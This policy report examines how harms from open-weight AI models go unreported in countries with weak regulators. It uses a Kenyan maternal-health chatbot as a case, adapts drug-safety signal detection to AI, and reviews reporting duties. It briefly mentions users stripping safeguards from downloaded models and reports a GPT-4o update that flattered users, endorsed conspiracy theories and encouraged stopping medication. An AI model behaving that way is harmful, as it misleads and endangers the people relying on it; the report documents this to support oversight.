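# Detecting and reporting harms from open-weight AI models in countries with little regulatory capacity

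## Open-weight models in countries with few regulators, and why their failures go unseen

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are widely used families of such models. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send their questions to those computers over the internet.

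Monitoring an AI product after release means finding out when it has contributed to harm and telling someone who can act. The developer of a closed model can do much of this work because the questions and answers pass through systems it can inspect. With an open-weight model, the work falls to the hospital, charity or company that uses the model (the deployer), the people who rely on it, and the authorities of the country they live in. In many lower-income countries, those authorities have few staff and little power over a developer in California or Hangzhou.

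### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe the consequences of publishing model weights in some detail. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what a developer loses by doing so.

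The main thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to see how people use it. The developer cannot monitor deployments, identify patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, all of which the operator of a closed model can at least attempt from its own records. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, because deleting the files from a website does not affect the copies people already hold. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The host of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, but a corrected open model helps only those who install it.

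Other people can also alter the model. They can adapt it to a language or a trade by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some people remove its safeguards, the habits of refusal and caution that the developer trained into it, and users without the skill to do this can download a version that someone else has altered. Tse and colleagues note that training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss this. Licence terms offer little protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Llama for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

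Publishing a model's weights does help people detect faults. A university or regulator that suspects a fault can obtain the same weights and test them without the developer's permission, which is not possible with a closed model. Tse and colleagues count this wider scrutiny among the benefits of openness. They also list others that matter a good deal in poorer countries: the model can run without a reliable internet connection, sensitive data can stay on site, and local developers can adapt the model to languages that commercial firms neglect.

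### How much use there is, and how little of it anyone can count

Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, attributes African developers' preferences to the practical concerns of cost, access and control. For example, the Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese open model to about a million legal files for roughly $25,000, and he estimates that a closed commercial service would cost more than $1 million. His estimate appears in *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in cost. In Uganda, a system called Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Its makers tried models from Meta and Google before settling on Qwen, according to allAfrica's *Les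 modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). Nigeria's government has launched GovGuide, a chatbot for public services that runs on Llama, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026). Meta built GovGuide with the ministry, but a model's developer is not usually involved in this way.

Totals are much harder to find. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that thousands of African developers took up Chinese models in the past year. It also cites a *New York Times* analysis of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models. Chinese open models accounted for about half of OpenRouter's use worldwide, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. For individual countries, Microsoft estimates that the Chinese developer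 DeepSeek had a market share of 11 to 14 per cent in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger (ClickOrlando, 2026). Microsoft uses data that its own products send back, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access (Microsoft, *Global AI adoption in 2025*, 2026). Much of the use it measures is probably of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which DeepSeek runs itself and which comes preinstalled on Chinese phones in many places.

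Neither number covers the case that matters most here, a downloaded model running on a local server or phone. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes a Swahili model small enough to run on a phone with no connection. People can use it without leaving a record with Google, Crane AI Labs or anyone else. The lack of good usage figures is therefore a result of how these models spread, and without those figures nobody can turn a count of harms into a rate.

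### One deployment, from developer to patient

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health. It has reached 3 million users, according to AWS (2025), the Amazon division that supplies its computing. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, the page for Jacaranda's entry in an innovation competition, reports more than 15,000 questions a day and lists Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria as the countries served.

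Meta published Llama 2, which was of little use in Swahili. When engineers at Jacaranda Health asked it in Swahili what causes headaches, its answer was a refusal to "use offensive language or slurs". They therefore trained it further on some 320 million tokens (words and fragments of words) of Swahili text, then on examples of instructions and answers, and called the result UlizaLlama. The sample answers in Jacaranda's *Model Card for UlizaLlama* are far better, though the one on places to visit in Kenya includes Mount Kilimanjaro, which is in Tanzania. A Kenyan reader would notice the error at once, but Meta wouldn't learn of it unless somebody reported it.

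Jacaranda then put UlizaLlama on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing model weights, which recorded 1,583 downloads in a month. Hugging Face can count downloads, host complaints and remove a listing, but questions put to a downloaded copy do not pass through its machines. On the model's page, Jacaranda invites others to adapt UlizaLlama for healthcare, farming, law and other fields, tells them to do their own safety testing first, and gives an e-mail address for feedback. At least one group has adapted it. AI4NNOV's *SALAMA LLM* describes a Swahili model, part of a speech system, that its makers tuned from UlizaLlama. Their licence permits commercial use, although UlizaLlama's licence forbids it and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. Safety warnings can also be lost when a model is adapted.

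The local organisation that fine-tunes a model is the first party with a real chance to notice a problem, if it tests the model. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, tuned two models from a version of Llama 3.1, one for maternal health and one for vaccination. Its staff report the results in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026). Two physicians rated answers to 100 questions in each field without knowing whether the tuned model or the original had produced them. Tuning halved the number of critical problems in the maternal answers, from 14 to 7, but nearly tripled the number in the vaccination answers, from 13 to 38. Of these, safety concerns rose from 3 to 15, mostly because of bad advice about keeping vaccines cold. Clinicians had written about a third of the maternal training material and none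 of the vaccination material, nearly all of which another AI model had generated from web pages.

The physicians nevertheless gave the two vaccination models almost identical overall preference scores, 4.16 for the tuned one and 4.14 for the original. Since doctors who read both sets of answers had no clear favourite, a parent who reads only one answer is unlikely to notice a problem. The test was small. Both raters belong to HelpMum, which makes a result unflattering to HelpMum more believable. The test does not show that HelpMum's public chatbots run these models, but the weights have been public for some time. HelpMum's Hugging Face page lists a vaccination model last updated in November 2024, almost two years before the evaluation appeared.

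Once a model is in service, its deployer is by far the best placed to see its failures. Jacaranda, for example, holds every question and reply. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, an abstract about its system, mentions an automated auditor that checks the quality of answers in live use. Nurses take over the cases that the model marks as urgent. AWS describes a case in which the model flagged a message from a woman with severe headaches and blurred vision, helpdesk staff urged her to seek care, and she later gave birth to a healthy baby. But the model both sorts the questions and answers about 70 per cent of them itself, so an urgent message that it wrongly treats as routine never reaches a nurse. Unless the auditor catches the mistake, nobody has a reason to look at the message again.

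The user sees only a text message. Many rural Kenyans live more than an hour from a health facility, so she may have nobody to check it with. If she follows poor advice and falls ill, the clinician who eventually treats her sees a complication of pregnancy. Such complications are common without any AI, so the clinician has no particular reason to ask about advice she received by phone.

If the clinician did ask and reported the case to the health ministry, the ministry would have to establish which model wrote the reply. UlizaLlama's model card lists Llama 2 as the base, while AWS and the abstract on the live system list Llama 3. The competition entry describes the system as "Gemma-based", and it seems to be the most recent account because it reports the highest traffic. This suggests that PROMPTS now runs on a Google model, in which case an official who relied on the name UlizaLlama would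 write to the wrong company.

In any case, the ministry is not closely involved. PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother, of which Kenyan counties pay a tenth and philanthropy the rest, according to the Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*. Jacaranda still largely runs the Kenyan service itself. eHealth Africa (2026) announced that the service opened in the Nigerian state of Kano in March 2026, with a target of 25,000 mothers. A fault in the shared model could now produce only a few odd cases in each country but too many to ignore across both, and no authority is in a position to combine the counts.

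PROMPTS is probably close to a best case, because one organisation keeps the records, employs nurses and has an interest in getting things right. Its public descriptions come from Jacaranda, its supplier and its funders, who report successes. An outsider cannot tell from these descriptions whether harmful answers are rare or just unpublished.

### What a regulator with thin capacity lacks

A regulator has little oversight capacity when it lacks the staff, money, technical skill or legal power to monitor a product on its own. It may lack only some of these, and the solution depends on which ones it lacks.

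*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty independent audits or assessments of AI systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa. By comparison, the United Kingdom has 524 firms that sell such checks, with more than 12,500 employees. Brazil, which is far from the poorest country in these regions, plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI up to 2028 and has set aside less than half of one per cent of that, about $21 million at most, for oversight and governance.

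Skill depends partly on equipment. A 2025 Brookings essay cites a survey of African data scientists in which 1 per cent had their own graphics processors, the chips usually needed to test a large model, and another 4 per cent paid to rent them. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Open weights are therefore less useful to investigators in these countries, because anyone may test the models but few people there have access to the machines that the largest ones need.

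Legal power is the hardest of the four to supply. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about its residents. Amnesty could not get access, even though this was a public system inside the country. The developer of an open-weight model may have no office in the country where it is used and no contract with the deployer, and may not even know about the deployment. A regulator in Nairobi can summon Jacaranda but has much less power over Meta or Alibaba, and neither company could recall the weights even if it wanted to help.

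Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is funding, not capacity. They say auditors appear where someone requires audits and pays for them, which nobody currently does. Their employer, Eticas, carries out such audits, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. Their argument still seems largely right about staff and skills, which money can buy within a few years. It is less convincing about jurisdiction, since no grant gives one country legal authority over a company in another.

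### What the incident databases hold

Where no regulator tracks AI harm, the public record of it consists largely of incident databases. An incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system led to harm. Two of the main databases are the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the AI Incident Database, an independent project that takes submissions from the public. In *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) calculated that the African share between February 2020 and July 2026 averaged about 1.3 per cent in the OECD monitor and 4.2 per cent in the AI Incident Database.

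Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, around 18 per cent of humanity. That is about fourteen times its share of incidents in the OECD database and about four times its share in the AI Incident Database. AI use is lower in Africa, so fewer incidents would be expected, but nobody knows how much of the gap this explains. Part of the gap may come from where the compilers look, since the AI Incident Database makes a point of scanning African news outlets and fact-checking services, and its African share is three times as high as the OECD's. Neither percentage separates open-weight from closed models.

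Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda thinks this reflects what is easy to discover rather than what is most common, and the way cases enter these databases supports her view. Someone has to recognise a harm, connect it to an AI system and make it public, usually through a journalist, and then the article has to reach the database. A faked video of a politician tends to meet all these conditions.

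Slightly wrong advice about vaccine storage meets hardly any of these conditions, because it is spread thinly over many users and each spoiled dose looks like an ordinary mishap. Harms inside institutions, by contrast, go unseen because the people who know about them have little reason to talk. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for welfare risk, and found that in practice it detected poverty. The firm delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody ever released it. A newspaper search could not have found the case until six years later, when Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the findings without naming the country.

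### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem since the 1960s. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before doctors identified the cause. Governments responded by building systems to detect, assess and prevent harm from medicines already on the market, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Health workers, patients and companies report suspected harms to a national centre, and a World Health Organization programme has pooled the reports since 1968. One similarity with AI is that rare harms can escape testing and appear only in wide use. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26 per cent chance of including even one case. Similarly, if a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 replies, a test of 100 questions will miss it about nine times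 out of ten, but a service that sends 7,000 automatic replies a day will produce about seven such answers. Because the same drug or model is used in many countries, a weak regulator can in principle learn from cases elsewhere.

The comparison with medicines has limits, because a medicine is usually easier to control and identify than an open-weight model. A medicine normally needs a licence, which a regulator can suspend, but an open-weight model generally doesn't. A medicine's packet shows its name and batch number, whereas PROMPTS changed its underlying model while users kept texting the same service. A prescriber or pharmacist also often knows what a patient took, but nobody plays that role between a chatbot and its user. These differences are smaller in many poorer countries, where people buy medicines over the counter, sometimes counterfeit ones, and drug monitoring has had to cope with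 that. An AI text-message service does have one advantage, because it can store the exact question and answer. That record is better evidence than a patient's memory of a tablet, as long as someone keeps it and lets an investigator read it.

People who agree that these harms go unseen disagree about the remedy. Iradukunda wants local researchers, journalists and civil society groups to document incidents and submit them to a shared, open database. Others doubt that voluntary reporting will be enough and would impose legal duties on developers and deployers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would have the funders of AI projects require independent evaluations that look for harm instead of waiting for reports. Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring after release, but they mostly emphasize what a developer does beforehand, such as keeping hazardous material out of the training data. The strongest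 version of that position holds that by the time a monitor in Nairobi or Kano notices a harm, the developer has already made the decision that mattered.

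## The case for open reporting channels that feed a shared database

A nurse in Kisumu who sees a chatbot recommend the wrong dose cannot tell whether the mistake was a one-off or a fault that affects every user of the model. If she and a few dozen other people send short reports to a shared database, someone reviewing them can notice a pattern that no single clinic could see.

Advocates of open reporting want a permanent channel through which anyone can report a suspected harm, with every report going into a shared database. This suits a country with little regulatory capacity because the regulator needs no help from the developer, no powerful computers and no authority over a foreign company. It does not even need to know how many people use the model. Drug regulators call this method spontaneous reporting, and their long experience with it shows its strengths and weaknesses.

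### How drug regulators came to rely on suspicions

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Doctors in several countries then delivered babies with missing or shortened limbs. The defect was so rare that most of these doctors had never seen it, but a single case in one practice could easily be chance. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately connected the births to the drug. McBride published a short letter in *The Lancet* that December, asking whether other readers had seen the same thing. By then thalidomide had harmed roughly 10,000 children.

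McBride had to use a journal's letters page to ask strangers to pool their observations, because there was nowhere else to ask. Governments then created permanent channels for such reports. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme for doctors in 1964. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the US Congress began to require evidence of a drug's safety before sale in 1938, when more than 100 people had died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which had been sold without any safety testing. In 1962 Congress also required companies to report adverse reactions to their drugs. *Sensitivity of Quantitative Signal Detection in Regards to Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* (Gahr, Connemann and colleagues, 2017) reports that 124 countries belonged to the World Health Organization (WHO) programme by May 2016. Their national centres send reports to the Uppsala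 Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which keeps the shared database.

### From a report to a signal

The requirements for reporting are deliberately low. By international convention, a valid report needs a reporter whom the centre can identify, a patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The patient's details can be little more than an age and a sex. Nobody has to show that the medicine caused the reaction, and Gahr and colleagues note that many national centres do not systematically assess this afterwards.

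An incomplete report is still useful, though less so than a full one. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Technical description of vigiGrade Completeness score* describes a score for how much clinically relevant information each report contains, with penalties of 10, 30 or 50 per cent for gaps and imprecision. Analysts can use the score to give fuller reports more attention without discarding the others.

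Next, staff translate the reporter's words into standard terms. If one doctor writes "came out in spots" and another writes "rash", a computer can count the reports together only if both carry the same code. Drug regulators use a dictionary called MedDRA, which has about 66,000 terms at its most detailed level and four broader levels. AI has no equivalent that everyone accepts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two schemes for classifying them, and concluded that some patterns of incident are inherently ambiguous and that some uncertainty is unavoidable. A new reporting centre would do better to start with twenty or thirty plain categories, such as "wrong dose" and "false claim about an official", than to wait for a perfect scheme.

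Once the reports have codes, analysts look for signals. A signal is a pattern that suggests a new or changed risk and is strong enough to justify checking, but it does not prove the risk exists. An expert can read a few hundred reports but not millions, so most centres decide what to read first using disproportionality analysis, a statistical test of whether a product and a harm appear together in reports more often than expected.

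### A worked example

Suppose a shared pool holds 10,000 reports about AI systems. Of these, 200 name a model called M, 300 describe wrong dosage advice, and 24 do both. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong dosage advice | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 24 | 176 | 200 |
| All other models | 276 | 9,524 | 9,800 |
| All reports | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Reports of wrong dosage make up 3 per cent of the pool. If M had no special connection with wrong dosage, about 3 per cent of M's reports should concern it too. The expected count is 200 × 300 / 10,000 = 6, but the pool contains 24 reports of wrong dosage involving M.

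The proportional reporting ratio is the simplest way to express the difference. Dosage errors make up 12 per cent of M's reports (24 of 200) and 2.8 per cent of all other reports (276 of 9,800), so the ratio is about 4.3. A common rule, which *Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS* applies to a diabetes drug, requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square, which measures how far a table departs from what chance would tend to produce, is about 57 here, so M passes easily.

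Ratios of this kind behave badly when numbers are small. If the expected count is 0.05 and one report arrives, the observed count is twenty times the expected one, although a single report means very little. The Uppsala centre's measure, the information component (IC), deals with this by adding a half to both counts, which pulls extreme ratios back towards 1. If O is the observed count and E the expected one, then

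IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)) = log₂(24.5 / 6.5) = 1.91.

A value of zero means the pair appears exactly as often as expected, and each additional unit doubles that frequency. A value of 1.91 therefore means the pair appears a little under four times as often as expected.

Analysts also want to know how low the figure could plausibly be, given the number of reports behind it. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2013), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, proposed a simple approximation for this lower bound, according to Oracle's *Information Component computations*, the manual for a commercial screening program. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs, has the formula in full:

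lower 95% bound = IC − 3.3 / (O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

For M this is 1.914 − 0.667 − 0.016, or 1.23. The exact method gives 1.28 and is available in a free statistical package, as described in the pvda R documentation's *Information component*. Oracle warns that the approximation runs slightly low for small counts, as it does here, but the difference would not change anyone's decision. The calculation runs on an ordinary laptop, and the approximate version takes a few minutes on paper.

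*Drug-associated hyperammonaemia* explains that the usual threshold in the WHO database is a lower bound above zero. M's lower bound is well above zero, so M and wrong dosage advice appear together in the pool more often than they would if they were unrelated, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The example also shows the value of pooling reports. If twelve clinics or twelve countries kept separate lists and the 24 reports fell evenly across them, each list would contain two. Two reports can never produce a positive lower bound, however rare the combination, and the simpler rule requires three. (The pvda R documentation puts the minimum at more than three, but its formula gives a positive bound at three if the expected count is below about a third.) The strong signal in the pooled data would therefore not appear in any of the twelve lists.

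Gahr and colleagues searched the WHO database for reports of drug abuse and dependence. Diazepam and lorazepam, two sedatives that doctors already knew to be addictive, stood out in the data of every country they examined. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders that some healthy people take to concentrate, stood out in the worldwide data, with 85 such reports out of 3,586, although the Australian, Italian and Spanish centres had received none. The United States had supplied 75 of the 85, so the shared database helped here mostly by giving other countries access to American evidence. A shared database of AI reports would also need at least one contributor that files many reports, ideally one whose people use the same models as people in the other countries.

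### How a signal can mislead

A positive lower bound for M does not show that M gives bad dosage advice often, or even that it gives worse advice than other models. Nobody knows whether the 24 reports come from a thousand conversations or fifty million. *The Agent Incident Registry (2026)*, a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, has the same limitation and states that it cannot be used to estimate failure rates.

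More seriously, the result depends on what M is compared with. Drug analysts call one version of this problem indication bias. For example, a heart drug appears in many reports of heart attacks because people with heart disease take it. Suppose that M is used only in health services, while most of the pool concerns deepfakes, scams and homework. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 reports come from health services, but these include all 200 reports on M and all 300 on wrong doses. Among health reports alone, the expected count for M is 200 × 300 / 1,000 = 60, while the observed count is still 24. M now looks considerably safer than its competitors, with an information component of about −1.3, even though the reports are the same. An analyst who published the first result without making the second comparison could lead clinics to replace a better model with a worse one.

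*Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* lists other things that can distort these ratios, including people's reporting habits and competition between products. If one chatbot attracts thousands of dosage complaints, it raises the expected count for every other model and can hide a real fault in M. Publicity can create a false signal. If a radio programme covers one bad answer from M, the next week's reports may include many retellings of the same event. If 18 of the 24 reports were retellings, deleting them would leave 6 against an expected count of about 5, and the signal would disappear. Six invented reports from a rival company would then be enough to bring it back. A database that anyone can report to therefore needs somebody to keep removing duplicates and checking for suspicious bursts of reports.

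The absence of a signal is even weaker evidence, because people do not report most harms. Gahr and colleagues found no mention of abuse or dependence in 123 Italian reports on methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention disorders, but they think such abuse probably occurs in Italy as it does elsewhere.

Drug regulators use statistics to decide which reports experts should read. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* describes an early trial of automated screening on the WHO database, which was receiving about 35,000 new reports each quarter. In one quarterly update, 1,004 combinations of drug and reaction crossed the screening threshold. Of these, 307 were potentially serious, and 53 of the serious ones involved new drugs. Only 12 of those 53 were missing from the standard reference works. A team that could never read 35,000 reports can investigate a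 dozen combinations properly, by checking the original cases for other explanations. An AI reporting centre would need a few people who could do the same with transcripts, including someone who knows medicine and someone who speaks the language.

### The proposals for AI

Several groups have proposed reporting systems for AI. They agree that testing before release will miss problems, but differ on what people should report, who should receive the reports and what should happen next.

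*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes the design closest to the drug-safety model. People who have dealt with a particular AI system report bad experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern meets a stated condition. Dai and colleagues consider combining the reports essential, and two American systems illustrate why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from the complaints taken together. The vaccine reporting system, VAERS, doesn't resolve individual complaints, but analysts watch it for reactions that are reported unusually often. After doctors noticed scattered cases of heart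 inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the extra risk was in younger men.

Existing AI incident databases do not meet this standard because their entries cover so many different systems that there are few reports about any one of them to combine. Dai and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no public system of the kind they propose is in mainstream use for AI.

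For an open-weight model, the natural administrator of a reporting channel is the deployer. Dai and colleagues point out that a company collecting reports about its own system has the most information and can correct the fault itself. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after users began complaining online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Meta could not do this for Jacaranda's UlizaLlama. Dai and colleagues also describe a channel run by a deployer, a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. A preliminary finding was that the tool made certain kinds of error that could affect patients' safety. The hospital could pass these on to the supplier and warn its own staff.

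But a deployer's reports cover only its own service, and it may prefer to keep them private, so someone outside has to maintain the shared database. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that independent projects often depend on grants and then disappear. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked whether delivery drivers were being underpaid, no longer exists.

Gailmard and colleagues are more worried about having too many reports. They advise starting with a narrow list of severe events that the main developers would have to report, and leaving milder harms to voluntary reporting. They fear that a broad definition would bury an agency in trivial complaints. That order may well suit a rich country with large developers, but in Kenya or Nigeria it is probably more useful to build the voluntary channel first. People can rarely trace an illness to a chatbot, but a nurse who catches a chatbot's wrong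 dose in time can report exactly what she saw.

Evidence supports collecting these near misses, events that could have led to harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A system limited to severe events would have excluded nearly all of these reports.

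Cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the researchers who wrote *Known Unknowns*, argues that a government can build such a system in stages, without large new budgets or agencies. They are writing about the United States, where they considered a $10 million budget for the AI Safety Institute too small, so a budget they would not call large could still be too much for a poorer country. Their suggestion that governments extend existing channels is easier to apply in such countries. Any country in the WHO programme has a national centre whose staff are used to strangers reporting suspected problems with doses. Adding an option to that centre's form for advice from a chatbot would cost very little. Reports of faked election speeches or bad crop advice would have to go elsewhere.

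*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes a different use for reporting. Reports can show whether existing authorities can already deal with the harms that emerge, so that legislators fill only the actual gaps. This is also a sensible use of a small legislature's time. The report also discusses thresholds for deciding which companies a reporting rule should cover, such as the computing power behind a model or its number of users. A threshold based on users cannot work for open-weight models, because nobody can count their users.

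Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including dams and pesticides. They do not recommend a single design, but identify seven choices that every designer faces: the purpose of the system, who reports and to whom, what type of incident counts, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The purpose constrains most of the other choices. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, and they will not do that if the recipient can fine them. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect reports from pilots and other staff. NASA removes the names and has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railways copied the scheme, only 23 of some 800 companies joined. A channel open to the public does not need companies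 to join, but their employees will report little to it unless they trust it.

A European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite poses more of a problem for open reporting. Consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent of the time and a government agency only 10 per cent of the time. These consumers had functioning agencies, and mothers in rural Kenya seem unlikely to be keener to write to a ministry. A national database that relies on direct reports will therefore miss most of the complaints people are willing to make. It would do better to collect them from the places where people already complain, such as clinics, helplines and the services themselves.

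Reports from so many places need a common format. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* provides 29 criteria for describing an incident, which the OECD intends as a shared benchmark that countries can adapt to their own laws. Common fields are important for the calculation above because two countries can only combine their tables if "wrong dosage advice" means the same thing in both. But the full list suits analysts better than the public, since very few people will answer 29 questions about a chatbot on a phone with limited credit.

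### A report form for a phone message

One workable arrangement is a short form for the public and a longer record that staff complete afterwards. The public form below has six questions. Someone reporting a harm could text one word to a free number and receive the questions one at a time in the language they choose. People who cannot read or have no phone credit could ring and hang up, and an operator or recorded voice would call them back.

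| Question | Possible answers | How the centre uses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What went wrong? | Own words or a voice message, with the original text forwarded if it is still on the phone | Staff choose the code |
| 2. Where did the advice or message come from? | A phone number, app, web page or radio station | Identifies the service, and through it the deployer |
| 3. When? | Date and rough time | Locates the stored exchange and exposes duplicates |
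| 4. Who was it about? | Me, my child, a patient, the general public; age and sex if relevant | Shows whether one group suffers more |
| 5. What happened to them? | Nothing, someone caught it; became ill; lost money; died; other; don't know | Separates near misses from harm and puts urgent cases first |
| 6. May we contact you? | Yes or no | Allows follow-up |

A nurse in a hurry could answer everything in one text: "Chatbot said give child 4 paracetamol tablets. From 00123. Yesterday. Girl, 3. No harm, I stopped it. You can call me." This fits within the 160-character limit of a standard text message and contains the AI equivalents of the four things that make a drug report valid: a reporter, a person affected, a suspected product and a suspected harm.

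The form has no question about which model was involved because very few users could answer it. A wrong guess would be worse than a blank, since staff would add the report to the wrong row of the table. The centre should get the model's name from the deployer and record it separately from what the reporter wrote. Reporters also don't need to provide proof, or be certain that the source was an AI.

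The second question also covers people who heard the problem instead of reading it. A farmer may hear a presenter read out planting advice that came from a chatbot, or hear a minister's voice announce a policy and suspect a fake. He has no message to forward, but the centre can ask for the recording if he gives the station and the time. Radio is also a good way to publicise the number, as long as the centre expects a burst of similar reports after each broadcast and does not mistake it for a signal of harm.

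A reporting channel should include two replies from the start. If someone answers the fifth question by saying that a person is ill, the next message should begin with the number of a health line. Everyone who reports should also hear back later, even if only to learn that eleven other people have reported the same service. Dai and colleagues suggest that people may report more if they can see that others have had similar problems, but nobody has yet tested this on a public system for AI.

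The database can be open without exposing the people in it. The centre could publish the coded fields and monthly counts, and keep phone numbers and original messages private. Wei and Heim found that fear of being identified is among the main reasons people stay silent, and that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. A clinic worker, for example, may well be reporting a tool her own employer chose. In a district with one clinic, the place, the date and a child's age could identify both the child and the nurse, so the public version should be vaguer about all three.

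A deployer that keeps its records can use the phone number and time from a report to find the exchange and show it to a doctor. However, the deployer can decline to search for it if the scheme is purely voluntary.

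## The case for legal duties to report

An organisation that finds a dangerous answer in its chatbot's records usually has reasons to keep quiet, because disclosure may lose it customers or grants, or lead to a lawsuit. Advocates of legal duties argue that a regulator that relies on voluntary reports will therefore hear least from the organisations with the best evidence of harm, since they often have the most to lose by sharing it. A duty also moves much of the work of finding incidents from the regulator to companies, which matters in a country with few inspectors.

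How well a reporting duty works depends on how it is drafted. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) divide the duty into four parts: who receives the report, what event triggers it, the deadline, and the consequence of not reporting. They argue that if any part is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. With open-weight models, who has to report also matters, because the developer, the deployer and the website hosting the weights may be in three different countries.

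The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides an example of a complete reporting duty. An organisation that suffers a breach of personal data has 72 hours to notify a named authority, which can fine it for failing to do so.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has two main reporting duties, which cover different products. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest this.

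Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or policing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights, but not near misses. Providers report to the authorities of the EU country where the incident happened, so this article offers no route for reporting a harm in Kisumu.

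The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, added Article 75(1a), under which one class of providers reports directly to the AI Office rather than through national authorities. The reporting deadlines stay the same. EU lawmakers have also been postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In April 2026, while negotiations continued, Signal AI's *Regulatory Watch Wednesday* (2026) gave the new dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as employment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 as in force, but it will probably apply to little before those dates.

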